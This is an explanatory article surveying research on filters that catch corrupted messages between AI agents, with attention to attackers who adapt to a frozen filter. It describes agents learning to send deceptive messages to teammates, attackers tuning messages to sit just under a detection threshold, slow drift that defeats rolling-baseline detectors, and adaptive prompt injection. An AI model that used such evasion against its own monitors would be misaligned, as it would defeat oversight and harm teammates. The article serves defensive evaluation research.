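# Anomaly detection on agent messages when attackers adapt

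## Message filters, adaptive attackers and who moves last

Anomaly detection is the search for data that depart from what is normal. Banks use it to spot fraudulent transactions, and manufacturers use it to spot damaged parts. Researchers have also applied it to the messages that AI agents send one another. An agent, in this literature, is a program that observes, decides and acts, usually as one of a team. Its messages are either vectors of numbers or text. If a team depends on messages, one corrupted agent can mislead the rest. A common defence is a message filter, a component between sender and receiver that blocks, down-weights or repairs suspicious messages, often using an anomaly detector that has learned what ordinary traffic looks like. But a corrupted agent, unlike a worn-out sensor, is controlled by someone who can observe what the filter does and change the messages accordingly.

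### Why agents send messages, and how they learn to

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) stated that communication is useful only when there are several agents and each sees only part of the situation, since a lone agent has nobody to inform and agents that all see everything have nothing to add. Traffic Junction, a simulation that Xue, Qiu and colleagues used in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2022), is an example. Each car sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it and can only accelerate or brake. A collision carries a 10-point penalty. A car at the edge of a junction cannot see another car two squares away on the crossing road, so it needs a message from that car to know it is there.

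An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, determine which action each observation leads to. In the model of Xue and colleagues, each agent has one policy for its actions and another for its messages.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, describes a cycle in which the agent receives an observation and its policy picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make choices that led to high reward more likely. The agent isn't told what the right action would have been. The goal is to maximize the total reward over the whole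 task, so an action that lowers the immediate reward can still be worth learning.

Messages that agents learn in this way have no predefined meanings. Foerster and colleagues explain that a sender benefits from a useful message only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it; otherwise training discourages the sender from sending it again. The two sides may settle on a private convention, but a designer cannot look up what a message means. The designer has to check it statistically, by measuring how closely its vector resembles those that honest agents have sent before.

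The same procedure can train an attacker. In the set-up of Xue and colleagues, the corrupted agent acts and composes messages as before, but a third policy alters each message before it is sent. The reward for that policy is the team's reward with the sign reversed. This makes it an adversarial policy, meaning one trained to make another system fail. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) identifies doing damage and avoiding detection as two goals for anyone who attacks such a channel. These goals conflict because larger changes, more altered messages and more frequent attacks all make the attacker easier to detect.

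### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". To build a detector, the designer collects honest messages and estimates their probability density *p*(*x*). A convenient anomaly score is −log *p*(*x*), which is higher for rarer messages. The detector flags every message that scores above a threshold chosen by the designer. The false alarm rate is the share of honest messages that score above this threshold.

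A team sets the false alarm rate by choosing the detector's threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also discards more honest messages. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the team loses about ten of every thousand honest messages, any of which may have carried information the receiver could not observe itself. Because the rate covers only honest messages, a detector with 1% false alarms may catch nearly all malicious messages or hardly any, depending on where their scores fall relative to the threshold.

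According to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, several standard detection methods tacitly assume that anomalies are equally likely anywhere in the space of possible data. This is reasonable for machine faults when nothing is known about where they will appear, but it is wrong for an attacker, who can put every message just inside the boundary of what the detector accepts as normal.

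### The order of moves

The defender usually collects honest messages, trains the filter on them and freezes its parameters. The attacker then trains with the filter in place, and so gets the last move. The defender has a good reason to freeze the filter. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults after the checks.

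A frozen filter does not adapt to the attacker, so the attacker can treat it as a fixed part of the environment. The attacker gets no reward for a message that the filter blocks and a reward for one that passes and does damage. Over many trials, reinforcement learning shifts the attacker's policy towards messages of the second kind. Gleave and colleagues formalize this for a two-player game in which the victim's policy is fixed. They treat the victim's responses as part of the environment's rules, which reduces the game to an ordinary one-player problem.

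The experiments involve simulated robots rather than messages, and the adversary can influence the victim only by moving its own body. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up, after less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1%, so odd behaviour defeated the runner only when it had been trained against that particular runner.

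In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who can tamper with what a victim observes, and a false message is one way to do that. They proved that for any fixed victim policy, the attacker can compute an optimal attack in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the environment. Finding the policy that best withstands such attacks is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in all cases. The result is less alarming for environments with astronomically many states, where even polynomial time is out of reach, although an attacker seldom needs the exact optimum.

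The order of moves has a compact form. Write *V*(*d*, *a*) for the total reward the team can expect with filter *d* under attack *a*. The attacker's best response to *d* is the attack that makes *V*(*d*, *a*) smallest. A defender who expects that response should choose the filter whose worst case is least bad:

$$\max_{d}\ \min_{a}\ V(d,a)$$

The player making the inner choice moves second, knowing the outer choice. Xue and colleagues give their defender this objective, and McMahan and colleagues treat defence as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. Some models instead have the adversary commit first, without seeing the classifier. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) has the learner move first, on the grounds that its owner is likely to publish the classifier. A frozen message filter should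 be modelled the same way even if it is never published, because every sender can observe its effects.

### Static and adaptive tests

Suppose the defender has a known attack *a*₀ and trains a filter *d*₀ to stop it. A static test reports *V*(*d*₀, *a*₀), the result against an attack that takes no account of the filter. An adaptive test lets the attacker design or train a new attack against *d*₀ and reports what the team has left. Because *a*₀ is still available to the attacker,

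$$\min_{a}\ V(d_0,a)\ \le\ V(d_0,a_0)$$

A full adaptive test can never give the defender a better score than the static one, so it only measures how much worse the score gets. The score depends heavily on which side trained last, which is the defender in the static test and the attacker in the adaptive one. In one case, a learned filter had restored a team's performance, but the team lost part of that gain when Xue and colleagues froze the filter and trained the attacker again. McMahan and colleagues complain that nearly all proposed defences for reinforcement learning target one specific, known attack, and they describe the result as a game of cat and mouse.

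*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares static and adaptive prompt injection attacks, which try to redirect a language model from its user's task by hiding instructions in text it reads. The static attacks were fixed templates from a benchmark. For each defence, the comparison uses whichever attack worked best. On Qwen3-4B, attackers reached their goal on average in 21.7% of attempts with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

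Adaptive tests can also overstate how well a defence works. Training finds a good attack but not necessarily the best one, so the defence's true worst-case performance may be lower than the measured one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *The Attacker Moves Second* that experiments cannot prove a defence robust and can only show that serious attempts to break it failed.

### Why the attacker gets to know the design

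Security engineers follow a rule that dates to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and replacing a whole design is slow and expensive, while changing a key is easy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the rule to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that a test should assume the attacker has complete knowledge of how the defence works. A defence that survives such an attacker will also survive a less informed one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

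They do allow small secrets if the defender can easily replace the secret after a leak and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A random number that the filter draws afresh for each message meets both conditions, but a fixed hidden threshold fails the second, because a sender who can tell which messages got through can find it by sending larger and larger values.

Xue and colleagues call the assumption that an attacker has complete knowledge of the model too idealistic for many realistic cases, and they give their own attacker no access to the network's interior. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because an attacker can adapt without seeing any parameters. It can train on the filter's behaviour, which reveals much of what the parameters would. When Nasr and colleagues tested detectors for language models, they gave the attack program the detector's confidence score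 as well as its verdict. Carlini and colleagues reject tests in which the attacker is unaware of the defence, because success in them is "necessary but not sufficient".

### A filter on a single number

A small example shows how much the two tests can differ. Each message is one number, and honest messages follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The filter blocks every value above 2.33, which 1% of honest messages exceed. A detector based purely on rarity would also block very low values, but only high values do harm here. A corrupted sender adds a shift *s* of up to 10 to its message, which does harm *s* if it passes and none if the filter blocks it.

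A message with shift *s* passes when its honest part lies below 2.33 − *s*. With Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, the expected harm is

$$H(s)=s\cdot\Phi(2.33-s)$$

The first factor rises with the shift and the second falls.

| Shift *s* | Share of messages that pass | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
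| 4 | 5% | 0.19 |
| 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Without a filter the sender does best with the largest shift, 10, and does harm 10 each time. Now the defender installs the filter and replays the same attack. Practically nothing gets through, and the static test gives a harm of about 0. Then the sender trains again, with the harm it achieves as its reward. It settles near 2, where about 63% of its messages pass and the expected harm is about 1.3. (The exact optimum is a shift of 1.88, but the curve is so flat there that the difference hardly matters.)

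The retraining is not guaranteed to work. A sender that starts with a shift of 10 and tries only slightly smaller ones earns nothing at 9 or 8 either, so it can't tell whether to go up or down. It has to try a wide range of shifts, or start small and work upwards. If the filter also revealed its anomaly score, the sender could tell even from blocked messages that smaller shifts come closer to passing.

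The three scores are therefore 10 with no filter, about 0 in the static test and about 1.3 in the adaptive test. The filter is worth having because it removes about 87% of the harm, but the static test makes it appear to remove all the harm. The adaptive result depends on the assumption that harm grows in proportion to the shift. If a receiver made errors only at shifts of 5 or more, the same filter would limit expected harm to about 0.02.

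The static test is also useless for choosing between filters. With the threshold raised to 5, the old attack with shift 10 still fails almost every time, but a retrained sender now does harm of about 3.4. Lowering the threshold to 1.64 limits the retrained sender's harm to about 0.84, but the false alarm rate is then 5%. All three filters get a static score of about 0, so a defender who relied on that score would pick the threshold of 5 because it has the fewest false alarms, even though it lets through the most harm.

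## A consistency filter tested against senders who know more or less about it

The corrupted sender in the one-number example was rewarded for doing harm, but a sender that only pursues its own reward can also learn to lie. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained such a sender in a team of simulated robots.

In the main task, coverage, six agents move around a 24-by-24 grid with obstacles and must together visit every free cell as quickly as possible. An agent earns one point each time it enters a cell that no agent has visited. It sees only its surroundings and its own trail, so it needs messages to know which areas the others have finished. Each agent's neural network turns what the agent sees into a vector and sends it to every agent within range. A graph neural network, whose connections follow the links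 between agents, combines the incoming vectors.

There are two variations. In split coverage, a wall with a single gap divides the grid, all agents start on the left, and only cells on the right earn points. In path planning, each of sixteen agents has its own goal, no two agents can occupy the same cell, and an agent earns a point for every step it spends at its goal.

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained the team to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards. Then they froze the team, replaced one agent, and trained the replacement to maximize only its own reward. They compared runs where it could send messages with runs where it could not. Finally, they let the team train again. The table gives the average total reward per agent over 100 episodes.

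| Task | Group | All honest | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sends | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| | Selfish agent | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

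Access to the channel raised the selfish agent's reward by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. The path-planning figure is the least reliable because the silent agent's reward in that task varied widely between runs (mean 17.8, standard deviation 19.8).

In the coverage task, the lies mostly transferred reward from the honest agents to the liar. The five honest agents lost about 65 points between them, and the liar gained 58. Lying was much more destructive in path planning, where fifteen honest agents lost about 287 points and the selfish agent gained only 20, even though it was not rewarded for harming the others.

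Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on honest traffic to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message vector. Honest messages decoded to the sender's true map, but the selfish agent's decoded to a false one, presumably because a teammate that thinks an area is finished goes elsewhere and leaves the cells free. When the selfish agent worked alone in a walled-off half of the grid, with nothing to compete for, its messages did not affect any agent's reward.

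Retraining the team removed the selfish agent's advantage. In all three tasks, the selfish agent ended up with less than it had earned without communicating, while the team recovered most of what it had lost. The result again depends on the order of moves, and this time the team trained last. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work, so the experiment does not show where a continuing contest would settle.

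### How the filter compares messages

*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) presents a filter for teams that cannot retrain whenever an agent starts lying. It assumes that the designer has no examples of the liar's behaviour to train on, and that the liar can be detected only through its messages. Agents close to each other observe overlapping parts of the world, so the filter relies on the expectation that their messages should agree.

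The messages come from a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an observation into a short vector, and the decoder reconstructs the observation from that vector. The encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the vector, so each message includes a margin of error.

A Gaussian process then predicts how the messages should relate to one another. It is a probability distribution over functions, which here map a position to the encoded view at that position. It treats the encoded views of any set of agents as jointly normal, with correlations that depend on the agents' relative positions. Another neural network learns those correlations from honest agents' data.

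With this model of honest traffic, a receiver can weigh three hypotheses about each sender:

- Truth: the sender's view correlates with its neighbours' views as their positions predict.
- Plausible lie: the message describes a scene that could exist, but one unrelated to the sender's surroundings.
- Implausible lie: the message could be anything, including encodings that no real scene would produce.

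The receiver considers combinations of these hypotheses for the whole neighbourhood. With six agents and at most one liar there are thirteen combinations: either everyone is truthful, or one of the six is telling one of two kinds of lie. For a combination *h*, let *P*(*h*) be its prior probability, *P<sub>h</sub>* the distribution of encoded views that it predicts, and *Q* the distribution that the messages describe. Bayes' theorem then gives, approximately,

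$$P(h\mid\text{messages})\ \propto\ P(h)\,\exp\bigl(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_h)\bigr)$$

Here *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the prediction *P<sub>h</sub>* fits the messages less well. The confidence of agent *j* in agent *i* is the total probability of all combinations in which *i* is truthful:

$$c_j(i)=\sum_{h\,:\,i\text{ truthful}}P(h\mid\text{messages})$$

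The receiver multiplies each neighbour's contribution by this confidence before adding them up, so a message with confidence near 1 counts almost in full and one near 0 hardly counts. In the first of two experiments, Mitchell and colleagues set the filter's sensitivity so that honest senders got an average weight of 0.9. This average is the counterpart of the false alarm rate in a filter that simply blocks messages.

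Suppose, in a simplified version, that each message is a single number, honest messages again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two neighbours' honest messages have a correlation of 0.9. When both neighbours send 1, the pair is about 3.7 times as probable under honesty as under a plausible lie. When one sends 1 and the other sends −1, the pair is about 3,500 times less probable under honesty, although −1 is an ordinary message by itself. A third neighbour is needed to tell which of the two is lying. With equal prior odds, a liar that expects its neighbour to report 1 can still send anything from about 0.32 to 1.90 before a lie becomes the more likely explanation.

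### Four levels of knowledge

Mitchell and colleagues sort bad senders by what they know. A faulty sender has no goal and just sends wrong messages. A naive sender has trained on the team's encoder and policies, but with no filter in place. A cautious sender knows that a filter exists but not how it works, so it keeps its messages within the range that honest agents produce. An omniscient sender has trained against the actual filter.

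The naive sender makes a static attack, and the omniscient sender makes an adaptive one. The cautious sender is a hybrid of the two. In the first experiment, it had trained against a simpler filter that judged each message alone, and Mitchell and colleagues then used it to attack the consistency filter.

In that experiment, six agents had to identify a 32-by-32-pixel image as an airplane or a car. Each agent saw only a 9-by-9-pixel patch. The agents exchanged messages and each made a guess. The attacker had to make the others guess wrong.

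The attacker could get stuck early in training, like the sender that started from a shift of 10 in the one-number example. Mitchell and colleagues therefore penalized the attacker for straying from its honest message during the first stage of training, then removed the penalty.

Mitchell and colleagues also tried two filters that need less computation. One ignored any message whose vector was too long, and the other scored each message's plausibility without comparing it to its neighbours. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy, where guessing would score about 0.5. The cautious and omniscient senders in each row are specific to that row's filter, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

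| Filter | No attacker | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.502 | 0.549 | – |
| Length limit | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.563 | – |
| Each message alone | 0.745 | 0.727 | 0.733 | – | 0.540 |
| Consistency filter | 0.762 | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.635 |

As in the one-number example, the static test barely separates the filters. All three removed more than 99% of the extra loss, the error measure the agents had trained to reduce, that the naive sender caused. The filters differ clearly only when the sender takes account of them. The length limit gave its cautious sender full weight, which is the same as having no filter. The filter that judged messages one by one left accuracy at 0.540 against its omniscient sender, not far above guessing, while the consistency filter kept it at 0.635.

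### Why 15% understates the filter

Measured by loss, the consistency filter removed 99.7% of the naive sender's harm, 97.5% of the cautious sender's and 15% of the omniscient sender's. It removed only 33% of the faulty sender's harm, but that sender did very little. The filter therefore appears nearly useless against a sender who has trained against it.

The 15% compares the same messages from the omniscient sender with and without the filter. They added 0.174 to the team's loss without it and 0.148 with it. These messages are mild because the sender had to get them past the filter. Against an unprotected team, an attacker would instead use the naive attack, which added 2.934 to the loss and cut accuracy to 0.502. If each team faces the attacker that trained against it, the filter lowers the added loss by about 95%, from 2.934 to 0.148.

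The filter looks less effective when measured by accuracy than by loss. The strongest attack lowered the unprotected team's accuracy by 24.8 percentage points and the protected team's by 12.7, so the filter removed about half the damage. Loss penalizes a confident mistake far more heavily than a hesitant one, while accuracy counts them equally. The filter was very good at preventing the confident mistakes that the naive sender caused, but less good at preventing mistakes in general.

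Mitchell and colleagues argue for the same kind of comparison. They would judge a filter by the damage that the strongest attack can do while getting past it, since no filter that barely affects an honest team's performance can catch every sender. In making the comparison, they say the unprotected team's loss increased by 678%, but earlier in the paper they give 578%. The lower figure fits their data, in which an honest team's loss was 0.508 and the attack added 2.934, or 578%. The attacked team's total loss was 678% of the honest team's.

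The filter also needs a preset limit on the number of liars. With eight agents and cautious senders, Mitchell and colleagues varied both this limit and the true number of liars. With the limit set to one, the filter scored 0.768 against one liar and 0.578 against two. With the limit set to three, it scored 0.751 against one liar, 0.737 against two and 0.707 against three. Setting the limit too high therefore lowered the score by about two points, while setting it too low lowered the score by nearly twenty, which is a good reason to set it high. Certified voting schemes depend on a similar limit on the number of corrupted senders.

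### The coverage task again, and a median that costs too much

In their second experiment, Mitchell and colleagues returned to the coverage task and its selfish agent. They measured how much of the area the team had covered after 58 steps, the time six perfect agents would need to cover all of it. An honest team with the filter covered 70.4%. With a naive liar and no filter, coverage fell to 44.5%, which is 63% of the honest team's figure (the paper's text says 64%). With the filter, the team reached 92% of the honest team's figure against the naive liar and 80% against an omniscient one.

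Without the filter, a naive liar had covered 43.1% of the area by step 345, against 10.0% for the average honest agent. With the filter on, the naive liar's share fell to 13.6%, below its teammates' 17.0%, so lying no longer gave it an advantage. The omniscient liar still covered 31.0%, against 13.4% for its teammates.

Mitchell and colleagues also tried an alternative that takes little compute, replacing the sum over neighbours' messages with a median. Extreme values have little effect on a median, so one dishonest agent cannot shift it far. The table compares the three ways of combining messages, each with a selfish agent that trained against it.

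| Messages combined by | No attacker | Selfish agent trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 71.9% | 44.5% |
| Median | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Consistency filter | 70.4% | 56.5% |

Under attack, the median did as well as the consistency filter, since the gap of 0.6 points is far smaller than the spread between episodes. Without an attack, a team using the median covered 50.9%, barely more than the 45.9% of a team that exchanged no messages, because the median discarded most of the honest information along with the lies. The median team's total rose when the selfish agent joined, since that agent didn't rely on messages and took cells greedily. In this task, the more elaborate consistency filter was worth using because it barely reduced coverage when there was no attack.

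Silent teams are a useful baseline because the channel can always be switched off. A team with a plain sum and a liar did slightly worse than a silent team. A team with the consistency filter did about 10 points better, even against a liar that had trained on the filter. The comparison slightly favors the channel, because the silent team had six cooperative agents and the others had five.

The 80% may also be too optimistic. Mitchell and colleagues trained the selfish agents with weights computed as if every agent could hear every other, but in the tests agents heard only those within range. They note that this training set-up made manipulation harder to learn. A sender trained under the test conditions might have done more damage.

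### What secrecy about the filter buys

On the image task, knowing the consistency filter let the sender do far more damage. The cautious sender added 0.008 to the loss of a team with the filter, while the omniscient sender added 0.148, about eighteen times as much. Mitchell and colleagues also tested the omniscient sender against a simpler filter that judges each message alone, which the sender had not trained against. The added loss was 0.106, lower than with the better filter. A weaker filter can therefore limit the damage more than a stronger one if the attacker has trained only against the stronger one, at least the first time the weaker filter is used.

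Keeping the receiving network secret can help even more. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied self-driving vehicles that share encoded laser scans to detect other vehicles. One vehicle sends another a message with a small, carefully chosen disturbance added. They scored detection out of 100.

| What the attacker has | Detection score |
|---|---|
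| No attack | 82.19 |
| A substitute network of its own | 81.31 |
| A substitute network and intercepted messages | 72.45 |
| The victim's actual network | 7.55 |

The substitute had the same architecture and training data as the victim's network, yet attacks built on it had almost no effect. Two networks can do the same job and still encode the same scene in quite different vectors, so a disturbance that disrupts one can have little effect on the other. Once the attacker could intercept messages, it could train its substitute to produce vectors that resembled the real ones. In a second task, which used images from several viewpoints instead of laser scans, attacks with interception lowered the score from 66.28 to 42.59, while attacks using the substitute alone lowered it only to 66.21.

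These figures describe an attacker who has to work from outside the team. A corrupted team member knows more, because all the vehicles in the study by Tu and colleagues run the same network, and all honest agents in the team studied by Mitchell and colleagues run the same filter. Anyone who takes over one of them gets a copy of what the others use. Secrecy therefore protects a team much better against outsiders who forge messages than against corrupted members, the attackers these filters are meant to catch.

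Hiding a classifier can even make it less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers decisions such as credit scoring, where applicants change their behaviour to get a better result. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from keeping the classifier secret, and gives a condition under which this price is positive and the owner should publish. A classifier built to withstand gaming relies on a forecast of how people will respond to it. If they have to guess the rule, they respond to their guesses, and the forecast is wrong.

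Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, quantify the effect when the classifier changes over time. In their model, people who cannot see the current classifier respond to a weighted average of past ones, with the weight multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step back in time. Depending on the setting, the worst-case number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, or by a factor equal to the largest number of different starting points from which people can disguise themselves as the same case.

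Neither result applies directly to message filters, because a loan applicant wants approval and may well deserve it, while a saboteur wants to do damage. But the model of Shao and colleagues does imply that anyone who knows the history of a frozen filter also knows the current filter, because the average of its past versions is the current version.

### When honest messages change

In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments, retraining the team defeated the selfish agent. Retraining also changes how honest agents communicate, so a filter trained on their old messages may then flag the new ones as an attack.

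Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, tested this on the same coverage task. They trained a cooperative team, then a selfish agent against the frozen team, and then the team again, for six million steps each time. Their simple filter rejected a message if its encoded vector was too long. It worked well on the original team, but after the team retrained, it rejected so many honest messages that it no longer helped.

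Piazza and Behzadan extend this conclusion to the Gaussian-process filter, though they did not test it. That filter has some protection that theirs lacked, because Mitchell and colleagues trained the encoder first and kept it fixed while they trained the team's policy. The same view therefore always produces the same vector. Retrained agents might still go to different places and see different things, which the filter would have to handle. A fixed encoder also prevents the team from developing a better code.

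Language-model agents face the problem more often, because their operators keep replacing the models. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried to detect a customer-service agent's failed runs by measuring how far the text of each run departed from that of successful runs. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher anomaly score than a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. When they changed the model that played the customer, the text detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547. A detector that used the agent's internal activations instead went from 0.781 to 0.810, so not every kind of detector is this fragile. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, ran 25 detectors on teams built from five language models and found that performance varied with the underlying model. Their benchmark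 lets users generate fresh recordings whenever the models change. Both studies concern ordinary failures, with no attacker involved.

The obvious remedy is to keep updating the detector's baseline for normal behaviour. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes checking at regular intervals whether agents still agree on what each term means, and more often when their models change quickly. But continuous updating can make slow drift look normal. In a simulation from *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), an agent's tool use drifted slowly while a detector compared its recent behaviour with a rolling history. The anomaly score rose to 0.388 and then fell to 0.270, because the drifted behaviour had become part of the history. A patient attacker could exploit this by shifting its messages so gradually that the detector stops flagging them.

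Piazza and Behzadan check a sender's next action against an observation that it also sends in readable form, without relying on past messages. The receiver works out what it would do itself given that observation. If the sender's action is much worse than the best one available, the receiver counts it as inconsistent and lowers its trust in the sender. Piazza and Behzadan call this a theory-of-mind approach, after the ability to reason about what others believe. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested a similar check as an extension of their filter.

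The method did about as well as the length filter on the original team, and retraining the team did not weaken it. But the method requires agents to see one another's moves and either share a policy or have access to each other's policies, and it requires a third party to verify their positions. It also labeled honest agents untrustworthy more often than it labeled the liar trustworthy.

The test was static, since the selfish agent had trained against a team without this defence. A liar that trained against the defence would have to act as though its lies were true to avoid detection. In the coverage task, that could reduce what it gains from lying. If it claimed to have finished an area so that the others would stay out, going back to collect the cells would expose the lie.

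## A learned message filter that was frozen and attacked again

Unlike Piazza and Behzadan, Xue and colleagues trained an attacker against their finished defence, a learned message filter. The filter did not withstand this attacker, so they tried training populations of attackers and filters against each other.

Xue and colleagues criticized the Gaussian-process filter of Mitchell and colleagues for suiting only teams that use attention, a mechanism that gives each incoming message a learned weight, and for neglecting attackers that learn. The second criticism is unfair, since Mitchell and colleagues did train attackers against their filter. A more important difference is that the Gaussian-process filter learns from honest traffic, while the filter of Xue and colleagues learns from examples of attacks.

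### The attacker

The corrupted agent acts normally and alters only its messages, and its teammates do not know which agent it is. Its adversarial policy takes in what the agent has observed and done, the messages it has received and the honest message *m* that it was about to send. The policy then picks the centre of a normal distribution, draws a vector *δ* from it and blends the two:

$$m' = (1-\omega)\,m + \omega\,\delta$$

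The number *ω*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the honest message the attacker replaces. In a variant, the attacker adds *δ* to *m*.

The attacker learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy. With *R* for the team's total reward, the attacker maximizes, in simplified form,

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[R]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert m'-m\rVert^2\big]$$

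The second part penalizes the attacker for straying from its honest message. This is a crude measure of stealth because it tracks distance from that message, not how easily a detector would flag the result. The penalty was also small, with *α* set to 0.001. When Xue and colleagues examined one StarCraft run, the attacked messages were quite different from the originals, so the first attack was probably not hard to spot.

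### The detector and the reconstructor

The filter is part of the communication channel and receives all the agents' messages together. Its detector gives each message a probability of being the corrupted one, and the filter samples one message according to those probabilities. A second network, the reconstructor, generates a replacement from that message. The other messages pass through unchanged.

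This detector has no threshold, so the designer cannot set a false alarm rate. Even when every sender is honest, the filter picks a message to repair. Xue and colleagues limit the harm from wrong picks by also training the reconstructor to return honest messages unchanged.

Let *π*(*i*\*) be the probability that the detector gives to the true culprit, and *g*(*m*′) the reconstructor's output for the corrupted message. The filter maximizes, again in simplified form,

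$$\mathbb{E}[R]\;+\;\beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(i^*)\big]\;-\;\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert m-g(m')\rVert^2\big]$$

The last two terms require knowing which sender is corrupted and what message it would have sent if honest, information that a simulator can supply but a deployed team doesn't have. Xue and colleagues added the true labels because a filter that explores a large space of messages without guidance tends to settle on a poor solution. With this training, the detector learns what one attacker's messages look like, so it is closer to a classifier of known attacks than to a model of normal traffic.

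The reconstructor depends even more on the attacker it trained with, because its only input is the corrupted message. It can recover the honest message only if enough of that message remains and the attacker alters messages in a regular way. Suppose an attacker always adds 3 to a one-number message, and the reconstructor learns to subtract 3. If a new attacker subtracts 3 instead, the same correction leaves the message off by 6, when it would have been off by only 3 without repair. If the attacker replaces the whole message (*ω* = 1), none of the honest message is left to recover.

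*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar objection. It calls correcting messages "not quite practical" because a useful message must contain something the receiver doesn't know, and an attacker may have replaced the message entirely.

### Freezing the filter

The main experiment uses predator-prey, a game in which three predators hunt six prey on a seven-by-seven grid. Each predator sees only the three-by-three block around it. A catch earns the team 10 points, but at least two predators close to the prey must attempt it at the same time. One version of the task has no penalty for a failed attempt, and the other deducts half a point. The predators communicate through CommNet, a method in which each agent receives the average of the messages that all agents sent one step earlier.

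An untrained attacker, which effectively added random noise, did not noticeably lower the team's return, meaning its total reward in an episode. After training, the attacker cut returns by 40% in the version without a penalty and by 33% in the version with one. Xue and colleagues then froze the attacker and trained the filter, and the team's return rose back towards its original level. Finally, they froze the filter and trained the attacker again, which cut returns by around 30% without the penalty and 20% with it.

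Xue and colleagues stopped the first attack when returns reached preset values of 23 and 20. These values and the percentages give approximate returns for every stage, assuming the filter had fully restored the team's performance.

| Stage | No penalty for failed catches | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 38 | about 30 |
| First attack, no filter | 23 | 20 |
| First attack, filter trained on it | close to 38 | close to 30 |
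| Attacker retrained against the frozen filter | about 27 | about 24 |

By this estimate, the retrained attacker undid about three quarters of the filter's gain in the first version and about 60% in the second. The team still scored about 4 points more with the filter in each version, which is a little under half a catch per episode.

These estimates could be too low or too high. With more training, the first attacker might have pushed an unprotected team well below 23 and 20, which would make the filter's benefit larger than 4 points. The benefit would be smaller than estimated if the retrained attacker missed the best attack on the filter, which is also possible. A fairer comparison would give both attackers the same amount of training, enough for both to stop improving.

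### Cars, Banelings and the two halves of the filter

In Traffic Junction, Xue and colleagues also attacked TarMAC, a method in which receivers use attention to weight messages. The easy version has one junction and at most five cars, and the hard version has four junctions and at most twenty. The table shows the share of successful runs.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9% | 94.9% |
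| Attack | 87.2% ± 4.7 | 88.8% ± 7.3 |
| Attack with the filter | 96.4% ± 1.4 | 93.2% ± 8.1 |

In both versions, the filter recovered about 73% of the successes lost to the attack. Only the result for the easy version is convincing, because the uncertainty in the hard version is larger than the attack's effect.

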